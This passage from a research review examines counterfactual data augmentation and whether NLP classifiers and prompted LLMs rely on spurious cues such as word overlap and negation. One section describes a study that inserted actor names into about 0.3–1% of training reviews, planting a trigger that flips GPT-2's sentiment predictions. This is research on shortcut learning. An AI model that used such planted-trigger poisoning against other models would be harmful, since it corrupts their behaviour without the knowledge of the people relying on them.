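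The same BERT models did much worse on the edits that people had labelled. For news, accuracy was 30.7% without augmentation and lower in all 35 augmented runs, even though the augmented models had trained on edits of this kind. With augmentation, accuracy rose in every sentiment run, by at most 8.4 points, and in 23 of 35 inference runs. Training on machine-written edits evidently does not guarantee that a model will classify new ones correctly.

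### Large writers, small learners

In these studies, researchers usually have a large model write the edits, then train a much smaller model on them. The table lists the trained models by size and includes Köksal and colleagues' experiment with false documents, discussed earlier. The last column shows whether the researchers also trained each model on ordinary texts from the model that wrote the edits.

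| Study | Writer | Learner | Learner's parameters | Ordinary texts from the same writer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Román Jaimes | gpt-5-mini | ELECTRA-Small | about 14 million | no |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama3, 7 to 70 billion parameters | BERT | about 110 million for the base version | no |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | BERT-base, ModernBERT, DeBERTaV3-base, T5-base | about 110 to 220 million, if ModernBERT was the base version | yes, but numbers not stated |
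| Bae and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | RoBERTa-large | about 355 million | paraphrases, but writer's version not stated |
| Köksal and colleagues | a language model | T5, five sizes | 60 million to 11 billion | yes, equal number, for one size |

All four 2025 studies trained models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Román Jaimes chose ELECTRA-Small partly to save computing power and left larger models to future work. These studies can show whether machine-written edits help small models, but they provide little evidence about large ones. Only Köksal and colleagues trained models of very different sizes. Their gain did not shrink as model size increased, but their false documents test whether a model answers from a passage or from memory.

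Other recent work trains larger models against spurious correlations by different means. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) split each prediction into two steps, which they call event estimation and event intervention, to reduce biases from pretraining. With 100 training examples, their 3-billion-parameter models outperformed ordinary fine-tuning and some larger models on two reasoning benchmarks. The method does not add label-changing edits, so its success is not evidence for CAD.

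Shuieh and colleagues did not use such edits on their Llama models either. For one instruction-following task, they trained the models with direct preference optimization, one of their two methods that also learn from rejected answers. Raising contamination from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, 3.2 for the 8-billion one and 1.6 for the 3-billion one. These single runs are weak evidence that contamination lowers larger models' accuracy more, and they don't suggest that size removes the problem.

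### What the writer passes on

Counterfactuals written by a large language model may improve the accuracy of a model trained on them without reducing its reliance on spurious cues, a problem that human-written edits mostly avoid. For example, when GPT-4o-mini turns a positive restaurant review into a negative one, it draws on what it learned in training about how diners complain. A model trained on the edit may pick up some of that information and do better on new reviews as a result.

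The remedy is another size-matched baseline, this time with ordinary texts from the same writer. Writing *S* for the learner's score with each kind of added text, always in equal numbers,

*S*(edits) − *S*(human texts) = [*S*(edits) − *S*(same writer's ordinary texts)] + [*S*(same writer's ordinary texts) − *S*(human texts)].

The first bracket is the benefit of changing the labels in matched pairs, and the second is the benefit of having the large model write the texts. Paraphrases of the seeds are the easiest ordinary texts to obtain, but they are a weak control. A paraphrase of a positive review only rewords a person's praise, whereas an edit that makes it negative also contains the model's own idea of a complaint. Entirely new reviews, written and labeled by the same model, would be a better comparison.

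Jin and colleagues compared their edits with both kinds of text. They generated the paraphrases with the AugGPT method, which they also ran with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives each learner's accuracy in per cent, averaged over ordinary test data from SST-2, IMDb, SNLI and MNLI.

| Learner | No augmentation | Paraphrases | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.2 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-base | 89.2 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
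| T5-base | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| ModernBERT | 91.5 | 93.0 | 94.3 |

The edits raised accuracy by 2.8 to 4.7 points, and the paraphrases alone accounted for 46% to 67% of each gain. ModernBERT, which had the highest baseline, gained least. This could be because stronger models need less help or because it had fewer errors left to correct. The four models are too similar in size to show an effect of scale.

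The closer control was GPT3Mix, a method in which the writing model produces new texts from a few examples and supplies the labels. It was tested only on the two sentiment datasets. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.75 points with GPT3Mix and 2.6 points with the edits across both datasets and all four learners, so about two thirds of the gain did not require edited pairs. The two methods may not have added equal numbers of texts, which could explain part of the remaining 0.9 points.

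Another result supports the same conclusion. Jin and colleagues had the writer break IMDb reviews into statements and put them back together, by their description without modifying the statements. BERT scored 91.5% without augmentation, 94.9% with the reassembled reviews added, and 95.4% with the full method. If the labels were also left unchanged, 3.4 of the 3.9 points gained came from rewording and 0.5 from the rest of the method. Raising the number of classifiers that vote on words from five to seven lowered BERT's score by 1.3 points, more than the rest of the method added.

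Some of the larger claims in *CoBA* also need caution. On the human-edited film reviews, BERT scored 52.3% without augmentation and 87.2% with the edits. But Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had scored 86.1% on human-edited reviews after training on only about 3,400 ordinary ones, so most of this 35-point gain may come from an unusually poor baseline. BERT-base also reached 91.1% on MNLI with the edits, above the 89.1% that Tu and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large. This gain is surprisingly large because spurious cues are still useful on ordinary test data, so removing a model's reliance on them would not normally raise its score so much.

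Jin and colleagues also trained models on IMDb and tested them on SST-2 and Yelp. On SST-2, AUROC was 63.2 without augmentation, 83.0 with paraphrases and 83.2 with edits, so the edits added almost nothing over paraphrases. On Yelp, the three scores were 61.2, 71.6 and 74.0. These scores may not measure sentiment classification, because the figure for a competing method, ReAct, comes from a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar text, which is a different task.

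#### Edits with and without a special objective

*SALAD* uses edited texts together with a new training objective, so its overall gain combines the effects of both. For each original text, Bae and colleagues made a second version with the same label by blanking out some words that rarely affect the label, such as pronouns and conjunctions. The objective pulls the model's internal representation of the original towards that of this version and away from that of the edited text. Qiu and colleagues used a similar objective with human edits.

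The experiments started from the same small sets of original reviews and SNLI pairs as Kaushik and colleagues. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The outside reviews come from Yelp, SST-2, a collection of food reviews and Twitter. The MNLI figures are for its "hard" pairs, the ones a classifier can't label from the hypothesis alone.

| Training | Human-edited reviews | Outside reviews | Human-edited pairs | MNLI |
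|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.3 | 85.6 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| With paraphrases | 91.5 | 89.6 | 69.6 | 74.0 |
| With human edits | 95.5 | 88.9 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| With CORE's edits | 95.2 | 89.9 | 57.3 | 62.8 |
| With DISCO's edits | – | – | 78.7 | 68.0 |
| SALAD | 95.9 | 92.2 | 80.9 | 74.5 |

On outside reviews, SALAD gained 6.5 points over the originals alone, while paraphrases gained 4.0 and random word changes, which need no language model, gained 4.8. Much of the apparent benefit therefore comes from having more text to train on. SALAD still beat the paraphrases by 2.6 points overall and by 6.7 on Twitter. Bae and colleagues do not state which version of GPT wrote the paraphrases, so part of that difference might come from the choice of model.

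The inference results are less favourable. Human, CORE and DISCO edits all lowered accuracy on MNLI, and so did Bae and colleagues' own GPT edits without the special objective. Those edits left RoBERTa-large at 68.8%, almost 5 points below training on the originals alone. With the objective, the model recovered to 74.5%, only 0.5 points above the paraphrases. (The corresponding sentiment results for the GPT edits without the objective match those for the paraphrases to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.)

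One likely reason for the loss is that Bae and colleagues turned entailments into contradictions and vice versa, but did not edit neutral pairs. Adding 1,112 such edits to 1,666 originals reduces the neutral share from a third to a fifth, which could make the trained model predict "neutral" too rarely.

A third task, detecting sexist statements, gives the clearest sign that changing labels can help where paraphrasing cannot. On human-edited statements, RoBERTa-large scored 49.2% without augmentation, 29.2% with paraphrases and 88.5% with SALAD. Paraphrases of the original statements apparently strengthened a pattern that the human edits broke. SALAD's gain over no augmentation fell from 39 points to 2.4 on statements from another source, where the three scores were 81.0%, 78.8% and 83.4%.

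### Edits aimed at a known cue

Román Jaimes tried more directly to break specific cues. ELECTRA-Small, first trained on all of SNLI, reached 89.4% on the ordinary validation set, while a version given only the hypotheses reached 61.6%. Román Jaimes then trained the full model further on 14,631 pairs containing the top phrases and their 14,631 edited versions. A second version of this further training also included 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs, newly chosen for each pass through the data.

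The test set consisted of 468 original examples and their edits. The main measure was pair accuracy, the share of original-edit pairs in which the model labels both examples correctly. Each original and its edit have the same hypothesis but different labels, so a model that ignores the premise scores zero.

| Training | Ordinary SNLI (%) | Original and edited pairs (%) | Pair accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
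| SNLI only | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Then seeds and edits | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
| Then seeds, edits and ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

The last row supports Joshi and He's finding that ordinary text limits the harm from counterfactual edits. Mixing in ordinary pairs kept the full gain in pair accuracy and reduced the drop on SNLI from 5.3 points to 1.0.

The 17.5-point gain is too large to be chance, but the model may have learned new shortcuts. In both training and testing, gpt-5-mini never made a pair neutral, so the model could have learned that a premise in gpt-5-mini's style rules out "neutral", leaving only two possible answers. The edits may also strengthen the word-overlap cue, because gpt-5-mini had to confirm the hypothesis explicitly in the premise to create an entailment. For a hypothesis that mentions a tall human, for example, it just added "tall" to the premise.

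Measuring how much of the gain depends on these patterns would require a test on MNLI, HANS or another writer's edits. A further control would give the model the same amount of extra training on ordinary premises written by gpt-5-mini.

### Counterfactual pairs in the prompt

Large models can also use edited pairs without fine-tuning, through in-context learning. The prompt contains a few labeled examples, which the model follows to label a new text. This requires only a handful of edits, so it is affordable again to have people write them. Using human edits also avoids the problem of a machine writer passing its knowledge on to the model.

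Fan, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Comparable Demonstrations are Important in In-Context Learning*, using OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and the human-edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues. They gave the model 4, 8 or 12 examples, either chosen at random or consisting of randomly chosen originals paired with their edits, and tested it on 500 texts from each source. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model was given edited pairs instead of random examples.

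| Test | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Yelp | +0.8 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Amazon | +3.2 | +4.8 | +5.4 |
| SNLI | −1.2 | −0.9 | +2.8 |
| MNLI, same genres as its training set | +3.5 | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| MNLI, other genres | +1.9 | +0.1 | +1.8 |

All 12 differences on outside sources are positive, as one would expect if the pairs discouraged the model from relying on features of one source. With 500 test texts, a single difference has a standard error of roughly 2 points for sentiment and 3 for inference, so most of the differences are not convincing individually. On Amazon reviews, accuracy with random examples fell slightly, from 86.8% with four examples to 85.4% with twelve, while accuracy with the pairs stayed between 90.0% and 91.4%.

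Fan and colleagues also asked the model to guess the instruction behind four labelled film reviews. One of its poorer guesses was that the task concerned reviews of comedies, which happened to fit the examples. Human evaluators rated the guesses from edited pairs as better than those from random examples or from examples that resembled one another.

The comparison matched the number of examples but apparently not the balance of their labels. An original review and its edit always supply one positive and one negative example, but four reviews chosen at random from a balanced set have a one in eight chance of all having the same label. Label balance can matter a great deal. When Fan and colleagues chose the 12 examples most similar to the test text, accuracy on Yelp was 83.8%, but choosing similar examples from each label separately raised it to 91.0%. The edits' 3.4-point gain on Yelp might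 therefore come from balance alone. A fair test would compare the edits with random examples that are also balanced.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) found that counterfactual examples in the prompt generally helped both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Examples containing a spurious correlation misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4 on natural language inference. This is some evidence that a more capable model better resists a cue that appears only in the prompt. But the two models differ in more than size, and OpenAI has since replaced both several times.

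## What a test must show before reliance on a cue can be called gone

When a model does well on a test meant to expose a spurious cue, there are three possibilities. It may not represent the cue, so that nothing in its internal vectors separates texts with the cue from texts without it. It may represent the cue but not use it to choose a label. Or it may still use the cue, but in a way that doesn't affect its score on this test. Anyone who claims that CAD or a larger model has removed a shortcut has to rule out the third possibility, and a single accuracy figure is rarely enough to do that.

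### Representing a cue and using it

Researchers usually use a probe to find out what a model represents. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the model's internal vectors, while the model stays fixed. If a probe can predict from BERT's vector for an inference pair whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, the vector contains that information. BERT may still not use it, because later layers can ignore what a probe finds, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

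Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a probe can detect a feature in a model even when that feature could not have helped with the model's task. They trained small inference networks only on MNLI pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the label. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison, starting from random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

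A model can even come to rely less on a cue while the cue becomes easier to read from its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, fine-tuned BERT with several methods, none of them CAD, that discount whatever a weaker model can already predict from a shortcut. On HANS items where word overlap misleads, accuracy was 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.3% after the most successful method. With the same change of method, a probe's accuracy at detecting overlap rose from 88.8% to 93.6%. Perhaps a model has to detect overlap to discount it.

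For most cues, the standard should be whether the model uses the cue, not whether its internal vectors represent it. A model that could not represent the word "horror" would misread reviews, since the genre is part of what they describe. Testing whether the model uses a cue requires changing the cue and seeing whether the answers change.

One option is to intervene inside the model with amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes as removing the information a probe has found and then measuring the model's behaviour. Because any removal might do damage, researchers also remove the same number of random directions from the vectors, a control that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes. But *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions,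 a probe relies partly on features that merely correlate with its target. Removing what the probe identifies as overlap could therefore also remove some of the meaning, which would change the answers even if the model doesn't rely on overlap. Editing the text is easier to interpret, because anyone can read what changed.

### How one model can score 99%, 90% and 80%

Suppose a task has two labels, and a model answers 80% of items correctly from their meaning and follows the cue on the other 20%. If the cue agrees with the label on a share *q* of the items, and equally often in both groups, the model's accuracy is

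0.8 + 0.2*q*.

The table compares this model with two others. One also answers 80% of items from meaning but decides the rest by text length, which is unrelated to the label here. The other, a stronger model, answers 95% from meaning and follows the cue on the remaining 5%.

| Cue agrees with label | 80% meaning, 20% cue | 80% meaning, 20% length | 95% meaning, 5% cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 95% of items | 99% | 90% | 99.75% |
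| On 50% (unrelated) | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Never | 80% | 90% | 95% |

On an ordinary test, where the cue nearly always agrees with the label, the model that follows the cue scores 9 points higher than the one that uses length. Where cue and label are unrelated, the two tie. The model that follows the cue scores lower only when the cue misleads. Even then, its score of 80% doesn't show that it relies on the cue, because a model that answered 60% of items from meaning and 40% by length would score the same. Reliance on the cue can be measured by subtracting accuracy when the cue always misleads from accuracy when it always agrees with the label. The difference is 20 points for the model that follows the cue on 20% of items, and zero for any model that uses length instead.

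The stronger model shows how scale might hide reliance on a cue without removing it. Like the weaker model, it follows the cue whenever it can't settle the answer from meaning, but it needs to do so less often. On harder texts, where it could answer only half the items from meaning, its accuracy with a misleading cue would drop from 95% to 50%. A model could therefore score high on HANS, which uses short template sentences, and still rely heavily on word overlap in longer, more complicated ones.

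An out-of-domain test can't measure reliance on a cue that doesn't appear in it. Toaster reviews, for example, are unlikely to contain the word "horror", so a model that treats the word as a sign of a bad review will rarely make that mistake on them. Kaushik and colleagues found that their simple classifiers also treated "my" and "will" as signs of praise and "your" and "even" as signs of criticism, and those words appear in reviews of anything. An average over Amazon reviews therefore reflects reliance on only some of these cues.

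An experiment with actors' names shows how completely an ordinary test can fail to detect reliance on a cue. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDb reviews after inserting one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. They then tested the model on each review with its original name and with each of the two inserted names. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over four training runs.

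| Test reviews | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

The model averaged 77% accuracy with the original names, and no problem was visible from that figure alone. Swapping in the misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the misleading name.

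Eshuijs and colleagues also found that much of the effect inside GPT-2 came from a few attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. In one check, they gave the model positive reviews with a random name but replaced the internal values along this pathway with those the misleading name had produced. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, a little over half the drop caused by the misleading name itself. This is direct evidence that GPT-2 used the name as well as representing it.

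### Changing the meaning or changing only the cue

Pair accuracy is measured by changing a sentence's meaning while keeping the cue, so "This horror film is dull" becomes "This horror film is gripping", and the model has to get both versions right. To measure cue reliance, the edit changes only the cue, so "This horror film is dull" becomes "This romance is dull", and the model should keep its answer.

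A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the example above, one model follows the cue on 20% of items. Both members of those pairs contain the cue, so the model gives them the same answer and gets only one of the two right. Its pair accuracy is therefore 80%. The model that uses length also has a pair accuracy of 80%, provided the edits barely alter the length. But reversing the cue changes the first model's answer on 20% of items and the second model's on none. Low pair accuracy shows that something other than the meaning is deciding the answers, but it doesn't identify what.

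The opposite mismatch arises when the editor changes the cue along with the meaning. For example, an editor might insert "not" to make a true hypothesis false. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears and "entailment" otherwise would label both versions correctly while relying entirely on the cue. The "and false is not true" stress test comes closest to changing negation alone. As Huang and colleagues note, it leaves the truth of the sentence unchanged.

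Most papers on CAD give separate accuracies for original and edited texts, from which one can work out only a range for pair accuracy. If a model labels *a* per cent of the originals and *b* per cent of the edits correctly, its pair accuracy *P* must satisfy

*a* + *b* − 100 ≤ *P* ≤ the smaller of *a* and *b*.

The lower limit applies when the model never fails on both members of a pair, and the upper limit when its errors overlap as much as possible. In the Kaushik comparison on film reviews, BERT trained without CAD scored 90.2% on originals and 86.1% on edits, so its pair accuracy was between 76.3% and 86.1%. With CAD, it scored 88.5% and 95.1%, so its pair accuracy was between 83.6% and 88.5%. Because these ranges overlap, CAD could have raised pair accuracy by up to 12.2 points or lowered it by up to 2.5.

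A later measurement suggests that the true pair accuracies lie near the lower limits. In Gardner, Basmova and colleagues' *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), BERT scored 93.8% on original film reviews and 84.2% on a new set of edited ones. With those scores, pair accuracy could be anywhere from 78.0% to 84.2%. The measured value was 77.8%, slightly below that range, perhaps because of rounding or because the two accuracies cover slightly different reviews. So nearly every failed pair had one right answer and one wrong one, as happens when a model gives both versions the same label. If the earlier BERT models failed in the same way, CAD raised their pair accuracy from about 76% to about 84%. That improvement is plausible, but the published scores don't establish it.

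### When the test edits resemble the training edits

Even a measured rise in pair accuracy would be ambiguous if the same people wrote the training and test edits. Kaushik and colleagues divided their reviews into training and test sets only after editing, so one worker's habits could appear in both. These habits are detectable, since BERT was right 77.3% of the time when trained to tell edited film reviews from originals, compared with 50% for guessing.

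In principle, a model could do well on both halves of the test set without reading the opinion. Leftover cues such as "horror" point to the original label, which is wrong for the edited review. A model could follow these cues in reviews that look original and reverse them in reviews that look edited. It would still be relying on the cues that CAD is meant to neutralize.

A rough calculation suggests that it wouldn't work well. If the cues point to the original label with probability *c*, and the model recognizes originals and edits with probability *d*, independently of the cues, the shortcut is right with probability

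*cd* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

Simple classifiers trained on reviews with the edited passages deleted were right about 60% of the time, so *c* is roughly 0.6. With *d* at 0.773, the shortcut gives 55% accuracy. It cannot explain BERT's 95.1% accuracy on edited reviews, though it might determine the prediction in some doubtful cases.

The vocabulary of the edits is a more serious concern. Editors turning a negative review positive often inserted the same words, such as "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". An SVM trained only on 1,707 edited reviews labelled 91.2% of the edited test reviews correctly but only 58.3% of the originals. An SVM trained on the same number of originals labelled 80.0% of other originals correctly. The first SVM did better on its own kind of review partly because the leftover cues are reversed in both the training and test edits, and probably also because the editors'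 praise and blame are more uniform. Part of BERT's gain on edited reviews may come from learning how these editors write.

The editors' style is a less likely explanation for BERT's 20-point gain on revised premises in the inference data, because BERT could barely detect that style. It distinguished edited from original text with 64.8% accuracy for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses, while always answering "edited" would have been right 66.7% of the time.

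A cleaner test would use edits by different people with different instructions. It could also include edits that leave the label unchanged, such as replacing "dull" with "tedious". A model that had learned to reverse its answer whenever a text looked edited would get these wrong.

### Scores near the top and bottom of the scale

Strong models are also harder to test because their scores leave little room for improvement. The stronger model in the example scores 99.75% on ordinary test data. If it stopped relying on the cue and answered every item correctly, it would gain only 0.25 percentage points, or about one review in a test set of 488. At that level, a gain of zero from augmentation is no evidence that the model has stopped relying on the cue.

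The practical limit on accuracy is usually below 100%, because people disagree about some labels. When Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 film reviews and their edited versions, they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits. BERT's 95.1% on the Kaushik edits is about that high, so those edits are of little use for comparing stronger models.

MNLI has a similar limit. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong according to the MNLI labels, and found some ambiguity in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 annotators had chosen the same answer as the model. At this level of accuracy, a change in training might raise or lower the score simply by moving the model towards or away from the annotators' preferences in doubtful cases.

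Very low scores are just as uninformative. RoBERTa, for example, scored below 10% on the hard half of HANS. Huang and colleagues did not report their own HANS-style results in detail because accuracy was consistently below 3%.

### Test items in the pretraining text

The datasets in this research have been public for years, so large language models may have seen test items with their labels in training text collected from the web. Such a model could answer from memory, and its score would then be weak evidence of whether it relies on meaning or on cues. Two studies looked for this effect on inference data, and neither found that memorization raised scores.

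Madaan and colleagues pretrained two Llama-style models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so they knew what text each had seen. They marked a test item as contaminated based on how much of it consisted of eight-token sequences also found in the pretraining text (a token is a word or part of one). They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the uncontaminated part. HANS had little or no overlap. Large parts of SNLI and MNLI did overlap, probably because their premises came from public sources, but removing those items made virtually no difference to the scores. The evidence comes mainly from the larger model, because the smaller one never beat chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS and so had no above-chance score that contamination could have inflated.

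In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) first deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy various models kept. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. The difference could have arisen because the models had memorised MNLI.

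The models were less robust on the first two rounds of ANLI than on MNLI, even though more of the ANLI premises appeared in the pretraining text the researchers searched. They searched the public training text of OLMo 2, a predecessor of two of the models they tested, for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and over 70% of items from those ANLI rounds. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared (1% to 4%), so the text contained many of the source passages but few of the actual test items. Models were also no more robust on items whose premises appeared in the text. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4. For the models outside the OLMo family, this text is only a stand-in for their own training data.

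Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's strongest control was a set of 368 new inference pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were deleted, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the others, so models can show this pattern on items they have never seen. The researchers attribute it to cues that remain after the deletion.

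Neither study covers the IMDb reviews, where leakage seems more likely because the originals were on a public website with their ratings. A model that had memorized an original review might give the edited version the old label, which would look like reliance on a cue. Kaushik and colleagues also published the edited reviews with their labels, so a model trained on those could have high pair accuracy just because it had memorized the labels. Testing on new edits of new reviews would avoid both problems.

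### Contrast sets

Edited texts may be more useful for testing than for training. Huang and colleagues concluded that paying crowd workers for edited training data had no obvious value, but they still recommended edited test data as a way to make benchmarks last longer. They had in mind the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test item, written by someone who knows the task well. The edits usually change the correct label but should keep whatever cues the original contains. The writer makes them without checking them against a model, so that the set isn't just a collection of one model's mistakes.

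Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets and scored models on contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. With one edit per set, this is the same as pair accuracy. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the original test, 71.1% on the edited questions and 59.0% on consistency. The BoolQ sets averaged nearly five edits each, which makes consistency harder to achieve than on the film reviews, where each set had one edit and BERT scored 77.8%. The researchers themselves scored almost the same on the original and edited film reviews, which suggests that the edited reviews were not simply harder or less clear.

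The edits take a modest amount of expert time. Most took one to three minutes each, so 1,000 of them need roughly 17 to 50 hours. A test set can also be much smaller than a training set and still be useful.

Gardner and colleagues provided no contrast sets for training because a model might learn new shortcuts from them. A model trained on CAD and tested on edits from the same collection could learn such shortcuts too, so a contrast set written by other people would test it more fairly.

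They also state the main limitation, that a contrast set can show that a model gets the distinction between labels wrong near a particular text but can't confirm that the model gets it right, because no one can write every possible edit. The same limitation applies to tests of cue reliance. If swapping "horror" for "romance" changes none of a model's answers on 500 reviews, the model doesn't depend on that word in reviews like those. It might still depend on the word in reviews that are harder to judge, so the swaps need to include texts on which the model often fails.

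## Whether instruction-tuned models still rely on spurious cues

CAD was designed for a model that learns a task from one dataset and picks up that dataset's cues. An instruction-tuned model, a generative model trained to follow written requests, can label an inference pair from a prompt without fine-tuning on SNLI or MNLI. If it still answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap, the tendency must come from pretraining, the instruction data or examples in the prompt. Editing SNLI would not remove that tendency unless someone trained the model on the edits.

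In practice the separation is less clean, because developers often include the standard datasets in the instruction data. For example, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's Flan-T5 on tasks whose training sets were nearly all in the model's instruction data. Outsiders don't know what the instruction data for closed models such as GPT-4 contained.

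### Prompted models on overlap and negation

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes Shortcut Suite, the broadest test of the old inference cues on prompted models. Its standard set is a balanced sample of 3,000 MNLI pairs. Three more sets come from the three parts of HANS. A fourth adds an irrelevant, true negation, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis. A fifth inserts "red is red" or a similar phrase five times, and a sixth rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible. Yuan and colleagues tested eight models on these sets, with and without three worked examples in the prompt, and with and without a request to reason step by step.

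The last two sets don't really measure cue reliance. Biblical English is not associated with any particular label, so a lower score there shows only that the model handles unusual text less well. Some of the largest drops were on the sets that test word overlap and negation, which are associated with particular labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given three examples, scored 61.7% on the standard pairs but 9.3% on HANS items where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise and the correct answer is non-entailment.

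Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason step by step. The next table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the three parts of HANS, for Meta's LLaMA2-Chat models and GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Examples in prompt | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong | HANS overall | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | none | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 42.1 |
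| LLaMA2, 13 billion | none | 98.2 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 54.3 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | none | 68.8 | 43.1 | 56.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 | none | 96.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | three | 58.6 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | three | 92.4 | 24.3 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | three | 99.8 | 2.8 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4 | three | 94.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 83.9 |

With examples in the prompt, the LLaMA2 models get steadily worse on the hard half as they grow. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model is worst and the 70-billion-parameter model is best, so the conclusion holds for only one of the two prompts. Results are also mixed for the newer LLaMA3 models, which Yuan and colleagues tested without examples. On the hard half, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on the broadest overlap items from 89.2% to 96.8%. But accuracy fell from 48.3% to 39.9%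 where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 40.1% to 11.1% where it is a grammatical unit of the premise.

All six overall HANS scores for LLaMA2 lie between 51% and 58%, and guessing gives 50%. None of these models could reliably tell entailment items from non-entailment items, and they differ mainly in which answer they give by default. A model biased toward answering "entailment" would produce the same figures without using word overlap at all, so the LLaMA2 results may not reflect reliance on overlap.

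The MNLI scores help to separate these explanations. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3% on the balanced set. The 70-billion-parameter model with examples scored 57.8%, so even if it got every entailed pair right, it must have labelled at least 36.7% of the other pairs correctly. On the hard half of HANS, it scored 2.8%. A general preference for "entailment" can't explain that difference, so something about the HANS sentences, most likely the overlap, was triggering the answer. By contrast, the smaller ChatGLM3-6B with examples scored zero on the hard half of HANS and only 35.6% on MNLI, so it was probably answering "entailment" to almost everything.

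GPT-4 scored 90.5%, well above the 77.1% that Tu and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large after fine-tuning on all of MNLI. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 made no errors on items in the broadest category of word overlap where the shortcut fails. It still got about a quarter wrong when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and a fifth wrong when it was a grammatical unit of the premise.

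Negation gave GPT-4 more trouble. Appending the irrelevant negated phrase lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%. Irrelevant text lowers accuracy even without negation, but inserting the positive phrases five times lowered it by only 18.2 points, compared with 31.3 for the single negated phrase. GPT-4 also predicted "contradiction" more often on the negated items, as expected if it used negation as a cue. The same kind of phrase did much less harm on film-review sentiment, where accuracy fell by 8.0, 4.1 and 0.7 points for the three LLaMA2 models, from smallest to largest, and by 2.8 for GPT-4. The effect of an irrelevant negation therefore nearly disappears with size on one task but remains large on the other, even in the strongest model tested.

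### What examples and step-by-step reasoning change

Examples in the prompt can introduce a spurious cue or weaken one. Yuan and colleagues tried two sets of examples with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three random MNLI pairs lowered its average on the hard half of HANS from 60.8% to 23.8%. Three examples from the shortcut sets left the hard-half average almost unchanged, at 60.5%, but raised accuracy on the easy half from 65.2% to 83.4%. Yuan and colleagues describe the second result as still worse than giving no examples, but in their figures, overall accuracy on HANS rose from 63.0% to 72.0%. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that edited pairs in the prompt helped the same family of models, though the three HANS examples may also have helped just by showing the model what HANS sentences look like.

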